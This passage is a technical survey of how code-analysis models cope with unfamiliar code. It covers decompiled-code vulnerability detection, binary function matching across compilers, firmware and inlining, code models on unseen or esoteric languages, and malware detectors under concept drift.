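When a second model analyzes decompiled code, unfamiliar code can cause errors at both steps. In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn assembly into C and another to find vulnerable functions in C source code. The detector found 44% of the vulnerable functions in original source code from projects that also appeared in its training data. It found 28% of those in decompiled code from three new projects, where only 14% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

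The unfamiliar projects, rather than the decompiler, seem to have caused most of the loss. When the researchers gave the detector the new projects' original source code, its results were almost the same. The evidence is limited, though, because only about 3% of the thousand or so test functions were vulnerable, so 28% amounts to roughly ten functions. The detector also misses most flaws in the original source, which makes it poorly suited to measuring how many flaws disappear in decompilation.

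## Matching functions across compilers, firmware and malware

A vulnerable function from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, may appear in the firmware of many routers, each built with a different toolchain. To find the copies, a matching model compares the vulnerable function with every function a disassembler finds in the firmware.

Most such models turn each function into a vector (a list of numbers called an embedding), and training brings versions of the same source function close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

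$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?*, trained a model called REFuSe on groups of three functions: a function *x*, another version *x*₊ of it, and a different function *x*₋. For a distance *d* and a fixed margin *α*, the loss is

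$$\max\big(d(x,x_+)-d(x,x_-)+\alpha,\;0\big).$$

With a margin *α* of 0.2, a match at distance 0.3 and a non-match at 0.4 give a loss of 0.1. The loss is zero once the non-match is at least 0.2 farther away than the match, whether the distances are 0.1 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.8. Training therefore places matches closer than non-matches, but it doesn't calibrate the similarity scores, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a match.

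### Bytes, tokens and graphs

One way to compare functions with little computation is to hash them so that similar functions get similar hashes. *Helping researchers find 0ld days* (Dullien, 2018) describes a 128-bit hash of this kind. Each feature of a function, such as a constant or a short run of instructions, has its own random pattern of 128 bits. At each position, the program adds one for every pattern with a 1 there and subtracts one for every pattern with a 0. The hash has a 1 at that position if the total is positive and a 0 otherwise. Changing a few features flips few bits, so the number of differing bits shows roughly how different two functions are. FCatalog, another hashing tool, works on a function's raw bytes and has no learned parts.

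SAFE, a neural network, reads disassembled instructions as if they were words in a sentence. *Code is not Natural Language*, by He, Lin and colleagues, explains why this makes learning harder. In `sum_array`, the compiler could swap the instructions that put 0 in eax and edx, or choose other registers, without changing what the function does. A model that reads tokens in order gets a different input for each version and has to learn from examples that the differences don't matter.

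HermesSim, their own model, removes such differences before its neural network runs. It converts a function into a graph that shows which operation uses which value, where the program may jump, and which memory operations must stay in order. The graph omits registers that only hold a value between two operations. In the graph of `sum_array`, the addition connects directly to the array element and the running total, wherever the compiler kept that total. The neural network then condenses the graph into one vector.

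### Nine models on five datasets

Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on five kinds of code in *EXHIB*. Their standard dataset contains 1.6 million functions from open-source projects, compiled for several processors with eight versions of GCC and Clang. The other four cover firmware for small devices, malware, obfuscated programs, and different people's solutions to the same contest problems.

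The table shows AUROC for separating matching pairs from non-matching ones. Gemini is a neural network that works on a graph of the jumps between blocks of instructions. Trex is a transformer that also uses short traces of running code.

| What differs within a pair | HermesSim | Gemini | SAFE | Trex | FCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Optimization level, standard software | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
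| Optimization level, firmware | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Optimization level, malware | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Obfuscation | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Programmer | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

HermesSim was almost perfect when both functions came from the same source code, but it did much worse on programs that different contestants had written for the same contest problem. In one problem, the program must determine whether a train stops at a particular station, given the start and end of its journey. One contestant's program moved the train one station at a time. Another only checked whether the station's number lay between the other two. HermesSim gave this pair the lowest score of all the matching pairs in the test.

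The two programs compute the answer differently, so their graphs differ. Fan and colleagues suggest that Trex did better because its traces capture what the programs have in common when they run. But SAFE, which uses no traces, did better still. The low score is also not a fault if the goal is to find copied code, because these two functions should not match.

Most models did about as well on malware as on standard software, but the malware probably resembled ordinary Linux programs. Fan and colleagues compiled it themselves from public source code with GCC and Clang, without any packing or unusual toolchain that the original makers may have used. The samples included versions of Mirai, which takes over internet-connected devices, and several programs that hide an intruder's presence.

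The researchers also retrained almost every learned model on each dataset before testing it. The firmware scores therefore come mostly from models that had trained on other firmware, and they don't show how a model trained only on desktop software would do on firmware. Trex was the only learned model they didn't retrain, and its AUROC was 0.20 lower on firmware than on standard software. But the scores of two retrained models, Zeek and Asm2Vec, fell just as much, so firmware may be harder for all of them. HermesSim had a perfect score on obfuscated code, but it had trained on obfuscated code too, so the score doesn't show that it can handle obfuscation missing from its training data.

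The models had 1.25 million standard functions to learn from but only 2,322 contest functions, which may have contributed to HermesSim's low score.

### From pairs to searches

An AUROC of 0.99 means a random non-matching function outranks the true match 1% of the time. In a search through 10,000 functions, about 100 wrong functions would rank above the right one on average. On standard pairs that could differ in processor, compiler and optimization level, SAFE had an AUROC of 0.86 but ranked the right function first in only 25% of searches. HermesSim had an AUROC of 0.99 and ranked it first in 91%.

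In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine tools on such searches, including their own DEJINA, a language model for source code that they adapted to compare decompiled functions. Their dataset has 7.3 million functions from 12,453 binaries, built in 320 configurations. The table shows how often each tool ranked the right function first on code compiled without inlining.

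| Tool | 32-bit against 64-bit, 10,000 functions | Any configuration, 10,000 functions | Any configuration, 100,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEJINA | 96.1% | 90.0% | 84.4% |
| HermesSim | 97.7% | 88.5% | 83.0% |
| GMN (graph network) | 76.8% | 45.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemini | 30.3% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| SAFE | 0.4% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The two best tools don't compare machine instructions directly. DEJINA's success fits the earlier finding that pseudo-C hides much of the difference between processors.

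Results from CLAP, a token model that the researchers used without retraining, give more direct evidence about unfamiliar code. Its original training pairs differed only in compiler and optimization level. It ranked the right function first in 81.6% of searches across compilers, but only 25.4% of searches between 32-bit and 64-bit code. Its training can't fully explain the gap, because other token models trained on this dataset did even worse between 32-bit and 64-bit code.

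### A simple model on Windows programs

Saul and colleagues trained REFuSe, a small convolutional network that reads raw bytes and needs no disassembly, on about 83 million functions from Windows programs. They compared it with more elaborate models on REFuSe-Bench, a collection of five test sets.

The score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result over all searches. A search whose first correct result comes third counts as 1/3. Where the researchers gave a range, the table shows its lower end. jTrans is a transformer, and BSim is Ghidra's hand-designed matching tool.

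| Test set | REFuSe | Graph network, retrained | jTrans, original | jTrans, adapted | BSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs from GitHub | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Windows malware | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Windows libraries, different versions | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Linux programs, first set | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Linux programs, second set | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

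REFuSe did well on Linux programs even though it was trained only on Windows ones. jTrans beat it on the second Linux set, but jTrans searched at most 10,000 functions at a time, while REFuSe searched all 4.8 million. Adapting jTrans to Windows programs raised its score on them but lowered its score on the second Linux set from 0.69 to 0.55.

These results seem to conflict with FCatalog's failure across processors, where comparing bytes was slightly worse than guessing. The scoring may explain part of the conflict. MRR counts only the first correct result, so if a collection contains several versions of a function, a byte model can score well by finding the one whose build is most similar. Saul and colleagues showed that a simple model beat several elaborate ones, but they didn't test HermesSim, so they didn't show that it beat the best one.

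The malware test used 3,095 real Windows files from 454 families, which makes it more realistic than Fan and colleagues' test. But nobody had labeled which functions were versions of each other, so a result counted as correct if it came from the same malware family, even if the function did a different job. The score of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model finds a particular function.

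Labeling also had a large effect on scores for ordinary programs, even with the model and code unchanged. REFuSe's MRR on the GitHub programs was 0.09 when functions with the same name in different projects counted as different, and 0.62 when they counted as the same. Also ignoring differences in the types the functions handled raised it to 0.73.

### When one function absorbs another

Inlining causes trouble for even the best models. One compiler may inline `sum_array` into a function that computes an average, while another keeps the two functions separate. The first build may then have no separate `sum_array`, and its averaging function contains a loop that the second build's version lacks. The first compiler may also simplify the combined code, so the inlined copy can look different from the original function.

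*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) explains how LLVM, which includes Clang, decides what to inline. For each call, LLVM estimates a cost and inlines the function if the cost is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 225 at optimization level O2 and 250 at O3, but only 5 when optimizing for the smallest program. If a function is private to one source file and only one call to it remains, the cost starts at −15,000, which makes inlining very likely. In coreutils, LLVM inlined 1,183 of 2,070 functions at O3, and 997 of those inlined no longer existed as separate functions.

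One study tested six matching models on pairs in which the compiler had inlined other functions into one of the two. Average F1 was 3.6% lower and recall 6.2% lower than on pairs without inlining. With compiler settings chosen to inline as much as possible, F1 fell by 12.6% and recall by 21.2%. Someone could choose such settings deliberately to avoid detection. The tests left out any function that disappeared at some optimization level.

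Abusabha and colleagues also searched OpenSSL builds for 12 vulnerable functions taken from two routers' firmware. For the eight from a TP-Link router, inlining lowered Gemini's MRR from 0.321 to 0.004 and Trex's from 0.286 to 0.048. For the four from a Netgear router, Trex's MRR rose from 0.550 to 0.625, but with so few searches, one changed rank can move the average a lot.

Shi and colleagues trained most of their tools only on code without inlining, so their tests on inlined code measure how those tools perform on code unlike their training data. In searches across optimization levels, HermesSim ranked the right function first 94.6% of the time without inlining and 88.3% with it. In searches between 32-bit and 64-bit code, inlining lowered its score by only about one percentage point, probably because a compiler makes similar inlining choices for both.

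The inlining difference between two versions of a function was measured as the number of instructions that came from functions inlined in only one version, divided by the average size of the two versions. If copying `sum_array` adds ten instructions to a 30-instruction caller, the difference is 10/35, or 29%. The average was 24% over all searches, but 73% over those where inlining differed and HermesSim failed to put the right function in its top ten. HermesSim evidently tolerates small inlining differences but not large ones.

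Training on inlined pairs can help. In *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, Jia, Fan and Xu trained a separate model for each of three inlining patterns, and together the models detected inlined pairs with 81% precision and 97% recall. Shi and colleagues doubt that such training would cover every pattern, because what gets inlined depends on the program.

### Searching real firmware

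Shi and colleagues also searched 3.7 million functions from 58 real firmware images for copies of 54 vulnerable functions. Three experts spent more than 300 hours checking candidates and found 1,442 copies, between 1 and 72 per vulnerable function. They checked functions with the same name as a vulnerable function and each tool's top 100 results, so the count may omit copies that every tool missed.

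HermesSim's top 25 results for each search had an average precision of 56% and an average recall of 68%, and DEJINA's figures were almost the same. Putting the functions that both tools found at the top of the ranking raised F1 to 59%, from 52% for HermesSim alone. The two tools fail on partly different functions, so agreement between them is some evidence of a match.

Of 500 confirmed copies of vulnerable functions, only 56% were vulnerable themselves. The others could be patched versions or versions from before the flaw appeared. A patch may change only a few instructions, which hardly affects the similarity of the whole function. The researchers also checked 500 highly ranked functions that were not copies and found a similar flaw in only one.

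### What a similarity score says about certainty

A ranked list always has a first entry, even when the firmware contains no copy of the function. A tool can report that it found nothing only if someone sets a minimum similarity, and the right threshold differs between models. On the firmware, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.98 for GMN, 0.79 for DEJINA and 0.49 for HermesSim. These thresholds gave F1 scores of only 12%, 45% and 40%, even though Shi and colleagues chose them using the correct answers, which an analyst wouldn't have. They conclude that thresholds are impractical for this task.

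Rescaling can make scores more comparable. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) tested six models that compare ordinary text. With a threshold of 0.8, between 29% and 73% of the accepted pairs were truly similar, depending on the model. After a correction fitted to each model, the range was 79% to 86%. The same kind of correction should be possible for functions, but it would depend on the share of true matches among the pairs used to fit it.

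In a search, true matches are a tiny share of the pairs compared. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of true matches and only 0.1% of other pairs. On a test set that is half matches, 99.9% of accepted pairs would be correct. In a collection of 3.7 million functions with 27 true copies, the same threshold would accept about 26 copies and 3,700 other functions, so fewer than 1% would be correct. The same effect of class frequencies makes a malware detector overconfident when malware is rare.

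A new toolchain can also change the similarity scores. Suppose matching pairs usually score about 0.8 and other pairs about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 works well. If inlining lowers the matching scores to 0.4 and does not change the others, the threshold rejects nearly every match, though the ranking is still good and a lower threshold would fix the problem. Abusabha and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, and inlining generally lowered recall more than precision, as we would expect if it lowered the scores of matching pairs.

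No threshold can cleanly separate matching pairs of functions from non-matching ones if their scores overlap. Fan and colleagues plotted HermesSim's scores and found two well-separated peaks for standard software, one for each group. For the contest programs, the peaks mostly overlapped. An analyst with an unknown binary doesn't know which pairs match, so a low score could mean either that the function is absent or that the model failed to match it.

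## Source-code models on programming languages missing from their training

Compilers and processors don't affect a model that reads source code, but an unfamiliar programming language can. Suppose a company wants to check its smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, for copied code. Programmers write many smart contracts in a specialized language called Solidity. If the company has labelled examples of copied code only in Java, a model trained on them may do badly on Solidity.

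### Three meanings of "unseen"

Like XDA, the function-start detector, most source-code models learn in two stages. In pretraining, they predict missing or upcoming tokens in unlabelled code. Task training then uses examples with answers, such as pairs of functions labelled as copies or not. Researchers call a language "unseen" in three situations.

- The language was absent from pretraining, so the model has learned nothing specific to it.
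- The language was in pretraining but absent from task training. The model has learned patterns in the language, but not how to do the task in it.
- The language is rare. The training data probably included some of it, but far less than of Python or Java.

For closed models, outsiders usually can't tell which situation applies, because companies seldom publish their training data.

### What can carry over

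Here is `sum_array` in Java:

```java
static int sumArray(int[] values) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++)
        total += values[i];
    return total;
}
```

A C# version of the Java code would normally differ by only two letters, the capitals in `SumArray` and `values.Length`. The keywords, loop structure and algorithm are the same, and many library names are similar. This makes C# an easy test for a model that has learned Java.

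Similar code can mean different things in different languages. In Java, `a == b` checks whether two string variables refer to the same object, while in C# it checks whether the strings contain the same text. A model that applied the Java rule to C# could report a bug that isn't there. Solidity has features that Java lacks, such as `msg.sender`, the account that called the contract.

Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023), in *GenCodeSearchNet*, a set of tests for finding code from English descriptions, measured how far the tokens of several languages differ from those of Python. If a token *t* makes up a share *p<sub>t</sub>* of one collection and *q<sub>t</sub>* of another, the distance is

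$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_t|p_t-q_t|,$$

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for collections with no tokens in common. The distance from Python was 0.55 for JavaScript, 0.60 for Java, 0.61 for Go and 0.80 for R, a language for statistics. But it was already 0.54 for other Python functions in which placeholders had replaced the function and variable names. Removing the names changed the tokens almost as much as switching to JavaScript did, so familiar names may be a large part of what two languages share.

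### CodeBERT and C#

In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) pretrained a transformer of the same name on Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. In an early test on a language missing from pretraining, they then trained and tested the model on writing English summaries of C# code, using 66,015 pairs of questions and answers from a programming forum.

CodeBERT scored 22.36 BLEU, compared with 19.81 for RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained only on English. A transformer with no pretraining scored 19.68, so pretraining on English alone hardly helped. RoBERTa with extra pretraining on code, but not on the accompanying descriptions, scored 20.65. Most of CodeBERT's gain therefore seems to come from learning how English descriptions relate to code, a skill that doesn't depend much on the programming language.

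The result shows that pretraining on other languages can help a model learn a new one from a moderate number of examples. But CodeBERT's pretraining included about two million Java functions, so C# was already fairly familiar. Pretraining also wasn't essential, since code2seq, an older model that uses the code's syntax tree, scored 23.04 without it.

### From Java to Solidity and Go

*Zero-Shot Program Representation Learning* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tried the harder case, in which the model gets no task training in the new language. Its method, Zecoler, starts from CodeBERT and turns each task into the kind of problem CodeBERT was pretrained on. To compare two pieces of code, Zecoler joins them, adds a hidden word at the end and has the model predict whether that word is "yes" or "no". It also inserts about ten artificial tokens and adjusts their values during training to draw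 on what the model has already learned.

The researchers trained on 5,000 Java examples and tested on Go, which was in CodeBERT's pretraining data, and Solidity, which was not. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Task | CodeBERT, Go | Zecoler, Go | CodeBERT, Solidity | Zecoler, Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting copied code | 91.7% | 96.4% | 65.4% | 79.8% |
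| Matching code to a description | 46.2% | 80.3% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| Judging a function name | 65.2% | 98.8% | 52.1% | 59.2% |

Zecoler did better on Go than on Solidity in every task, as one would expect if pretraining matters. But the data also differed. For detecting copies, the Java and Go programs came from programming contests, while the Solidity programs were real smart contracts.

Zecoler did better on the three Solidity tasks with 300 Solidity examples and no Java ones than with thousands of Java examples. Its accuracy with the 300 Solidity examples was 94.3%, 90.1% and 88.8%. A company that has only Java labels might therefore do best to label a few hundred Solidity examples.

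### Detecting machine-written code

Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025), in *CoDet-M4*, trained detectors on C++, Python and Java to tell code written by language models from code written by people. They tested the detectors on 6,388 samples in C#, Go, JavaScript, PHP and Ruby, and separately on short snippets and beginners' exercises, whereas the training data had whole functions and classes. The table shows F1 averaged over model-written and human-written code. UniXcoder and CodeT5 are pretrained code models like CodeBERT, and CatBoost uses features the researchers chose by hand.

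| Detector | Training languages | New languages | Snippets and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 98.7% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| CodeT5 | 98.4% | 71.5% | 58.2% |
| CodeBERT | 95.7% | 58.8% | 43.2% |
| CatBoost | 88.8% | 53.4% | 50.6% |

The top three detectors scored within three points of each other on familiar languages but 30 points apart on new ones, so a good score on familiar languages is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on new ones. Switching to a different kind of code hurt performance more than switching to a new language.

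On JavaScript, the hardest language, UniXcoder's F1 was 81.5% and CodeT5's was 34.8%. UniXcoder scored at least 90% on C#, Go and PHP. Orel and colleagues suggest that JavaScript is harder because of its loose style, and that Go and PHP are easier because they resemble C++ and Python. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5 scored ten points lower on C# than on Go even though C# is very close to Java.

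Pretraining on a language didn't guarantee good results either. CodeBERT's pretraining included two million JavaScript functions, but its F1 on JavaScript was 26.8%. Its precision and recall were about what a detector would get by giving nearly every sample the same label.

### Training on translated programs

More recent work suggests that how a model learns the languages it sees affects how well its skills transfer to others. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. They trained the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 to solve contest problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Results improved steadily when the model trained in the test language, but training in any of ten other languages helped little on average and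 sometimes made results worse.

Text collections contain many translations, which help a model connect words with the same meaning in different human languages. The researchers suspect that models lack this help with programming languages, because the same program rarely exists in several of them. They therefore used a larger model to translate Python solutions to 3,111 problems into other programming languages, and kept only the translations that passed the problems' tests.

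Before the reinforcement learning, they trained versions of the model on different mixtures of 142,000 solutions. One mixture was in a single language. Another covered eight languages, with each problem solved in only one of them. The third had solutions to every problem in all eight.

Of the three mixtures, the one with translations transferred best to Go, PHP and Ruby, which none of them included. When reinforcement learning used C++, the eight-language mixture without translations came second. The two eight-language mixtures had equal numbers of problems and solutions, so the translations themselves must have helped. Programs that do the same thing also had more similar internal representations in the model, even in languages missing from the mixtures.

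Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged whether a given program solves a problem, which is closer to what an analyst does. They point out that transfer between languages matters more for this task in practice, because a model that judges code needs labelled programs in each language, while a model that writes code can train in any language using the same problems and tests.

### Five deliberately strange languages

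Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested much stronger models on languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. Their benchmark, first released in March 2026, has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to sorting and counting primes, which a model must solve in each of five languages:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them.
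- Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid, and the program can run in four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which the characters' dialogue does the computing.

These languages do appear in public code, but rarely. In May 2026, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

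This Brainfuck program was one model's first attempt at adding two whole numbers:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The first comma reads one character into the current cell, `>` moves one cell to the right, and the second comma reads another character. The code in square brackets adds one to the first cell and subtracts one from the second, repeating until the second cell is zero. The program then moves back to the first cell and prints it. The addition works, but the program adds character codes instead of numbers. Given "5 7", it reads the character 5 (code 53) and the space (code 32), and prints the character with code 85, which is U. The correct output is 12. A correct program has to read numbers of several digits, handle minus signs and convert the result back into digits, without named variables.

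The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received full documentation for the language. The best models solved all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five unfamiliar languages, and all the problems they solved there came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Showing the models the results of failed tests for up to five rounds helped somewhat more and produced the 11.2% score.

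### The same problems with tools

The newest results, from June 2026, are very different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could run their code without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly.

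| Language | GPT-5.4 without tools (best method) | GPT-5.4 with tools | Claude Opus 4.6 with tools | Kimi K2.5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. In March, the best agent score on Brainfuck had been 13.8%, according to Sharma and Chopra's project page for *EsoLang-Bench*.

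The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Opus 4.6 first hand-wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program to add two numbers, but the program failed. The agent then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte Brainfuck output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working parts.

Forbidding this method lowered Opus's score on Brainfuck from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five problems it had solved without tools, so running and correcting its code must have helped too.

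Weaker agents needed more than written advice to use a generator. That advice left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 solved Brainfuck problems, but a small Python library for building generators raised its score to 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the library.

### Algorithms or awkward notation

Sharma and Chopra present their benchmark as a test of "genuine reasoning". The models solved the same problems in Python, so their low scores without tools don't show that they failed to understand the algorithms. They lacked a reliable way to express those algorithms in a notation designed to be difficult. Nobody measured how well human programmers would do under the same conditions.

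The zero for Whitespace may be even weaker evidence about the models' reasoning. The models kept adding visible characters, such as a line of English before the program. Whitespace normally ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected any program that contained them. The three worked examples also appear to have been solutions to problems in the test, so a model could have scored 3.8% just by copying them. Every model still scored zero, which suggests that the difficulty was producing invisible text.

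It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the languages being rare. Sharma and Chopra argue that rarity is the main cause, because AI systems have solved olympiad-level mathematics and do well in less common languages such as Rust, but neither comparison involves a deliberately awkward notation. They also say that models mostly wrote valid code with wrong logic in the more common languages and invalid code in the rarest. However, they count Whitespace among the rarest and Befunge-98 among the more common, even though their own figures show 125 projects for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98. They acknowledge that settling the question would take an experiment in which models had different amounts of training on invented languages of equal difficulty.

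For code analysis, the larger limitation is that the benchmark tests only writing programs. An agent can write Python that generates Brainfuck, but an analyst starts with a program already written in the unfamiliar language. An agent might first translate that program into a familiar language, much as Ghidra turns machine code into pseudo-C, or run it and observe what it does. The agents' success at writing programs makes both approaches seem plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

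## Malware detectors on later samples and new families

A malware detector can encounter unfamiliar code even if the programming language, processor and compiler stay the same, because malware changes. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026), attackers modify their programs to add functions and to evade detection. Harmless programs change too, for instance when a new version of Android gives programmers new functions to call.

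Chen, Ding and Wagner found that the F1 of an Android malware detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Alharbi and Syed (2026) cite this result in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

For years, researchers mostly tested detectors by randomly splitting a collection of files into training and test sets. This puts some members of nearly every malware family in the training set, so most of the malware in the test set belongs to families the detector was trained on. In real use, a detector must also classify malware from new families that were not in its training data.

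*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this had inflated the scores. It tested two well-known detectors on a collection of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid classifies apps by which functions call which others. The table shows F1 with random splits, and with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. The share of malware is the same in training and testing.

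| | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained on past, tested on future | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, Drebin lost about a third of its F1 score and MaMaDroid lost more than half. With 90% malware, the loss almost disappeared, but only because the test was too easy. A detector that called every app malicious would get an F1 of 0.95 on it. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware.

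Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimate at about 10% for Android. And the benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates, since otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malware is older than a certain Android function, every app in the dataset that calls the function is benign.

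They also proposed a score for how well a detector ages, the area under time. If a measure such as F1 has the values *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f<sub>N</sub>* in *N* successive months, the first and last months count half as much as the others:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1+f_N}{2}+\sum_{k=2}^{N-1}f_k\right).$$

If monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the normalized area under their curve is 0.7. On this measure, Drebin scored 0.58 over 24 months, and a neural network using the same features scored 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months. The two had performed about equally on random splits.

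The obvious remedy is to retrain. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared retraining detectors at fixed intervals with retraining them only when a statistical test showed that the incoming files had changed. The second method was nearly as accurate and needed far fewer retrained models. But retraining needs labels, and the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining. Much of the research tries to identify the files that a detector is likely to get wrong, so that analysts can look at those first.

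### CADE and distance from a family's centre

Softmax only scores known families against one another, so it can give a file from a new family a high probability of belonging to one of them. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the file with the members of each known family.

It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from it. For a pair of files *i* and *j* whose compressed versions lie a distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* apart, the training loss also includes

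$$(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\max(m-d_{ij},0)^2,$$

where *y<sub>ij</sub>* is 0 if the files belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. The first term pulls relatives together. The second pushes unrelated files apart until they are at least *m* away from each other.

CADE then averages the compressed members of each family to find its centre, and measures how far each member lies from it. Suppose five Ramnit files lie at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0. The median is 1.3. The distances differ from this median by 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.7, and the median of those differences is 0.2. Multiplying that by 1.48, the usual constant, gives a typical spread of 0.296. A new file at a distance of 2.6 gets a score of (2.6 − 1.3)/0.296, or about 4.4. CADE's cut-off is 3.5, so the file is an outlier for Ramnit. If it is also an outlier for every other family, CADE flags it as unfamiliar. A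 loosely grouped family has a larger spread, so its members can lie farther out without being flagged.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families, hiding one family at a time from training. CADE picked out the hidden family with an average F1 of 0.96, while an ordinary autoencoder, trained without the family labels, scored 0.72. On a security company's Windows malware, CADE was trained on 10 families and scored 0.95 when tested on 160 new ones.

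CADE did worst when the hidden family was FakeInstaller. To keep the split in time order, the researchers had to cut the data at a date when two other families, GingerMaster and Plankton, had few members. CADE then flagged many later members of these two families as unfamiliar. The scoring rules counted these flags as errors, but an analyst might well want to see such files.

### Transcendent and conformal p-values

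Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, and its successor Transcendent, by Barbero and colleagues, can be added to almost any classifier. They need a nonconformity score *α*, a number that is higher the less a file resembles earlier examples of a class. It could be the distance from the class's centre, or simply the classifier's own probability with a minus sign in front. The p-value of a new file is the share of earlier examples in the predicted class that were at least as unusual:

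$$p=\frac{\#\{\alpha\in S:\alpha\ge\alpha^*\}}{|S|},$$

where *S* holds the scores of the earlier examples and *α*\* is the new file's score.

Suppose a detector labels a file malicious. The file's score is 1.0, and ten known malicious files have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. Two of the ten scores are at least 1.0, so the file's p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. Each class has its own threshold. If the threshold for malicious files is 0.25, the file goes into quarantine because its p-value is lower. A file with a score of 0.5 would have a p-value of 0.6 and would not be quarantined.

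A p-value of 0.2 for the malicious class means that about a fifth of ordinary malicious files look at least as odd as this one, not that the label has a 20% chance of being right. Barbero and colleagues call the p-value of the predicted class its "credibility". They also compute a "confidence", which is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class. In one of their examples, the two classes have p-values of 0.32 and 0.08. Confidence in the first class is 0.92 because the second fits so badly, but its credibility is only 0.32. A softmax probability also compares the classes with each other, but it doesn't measure how well the file fits the predicted class.

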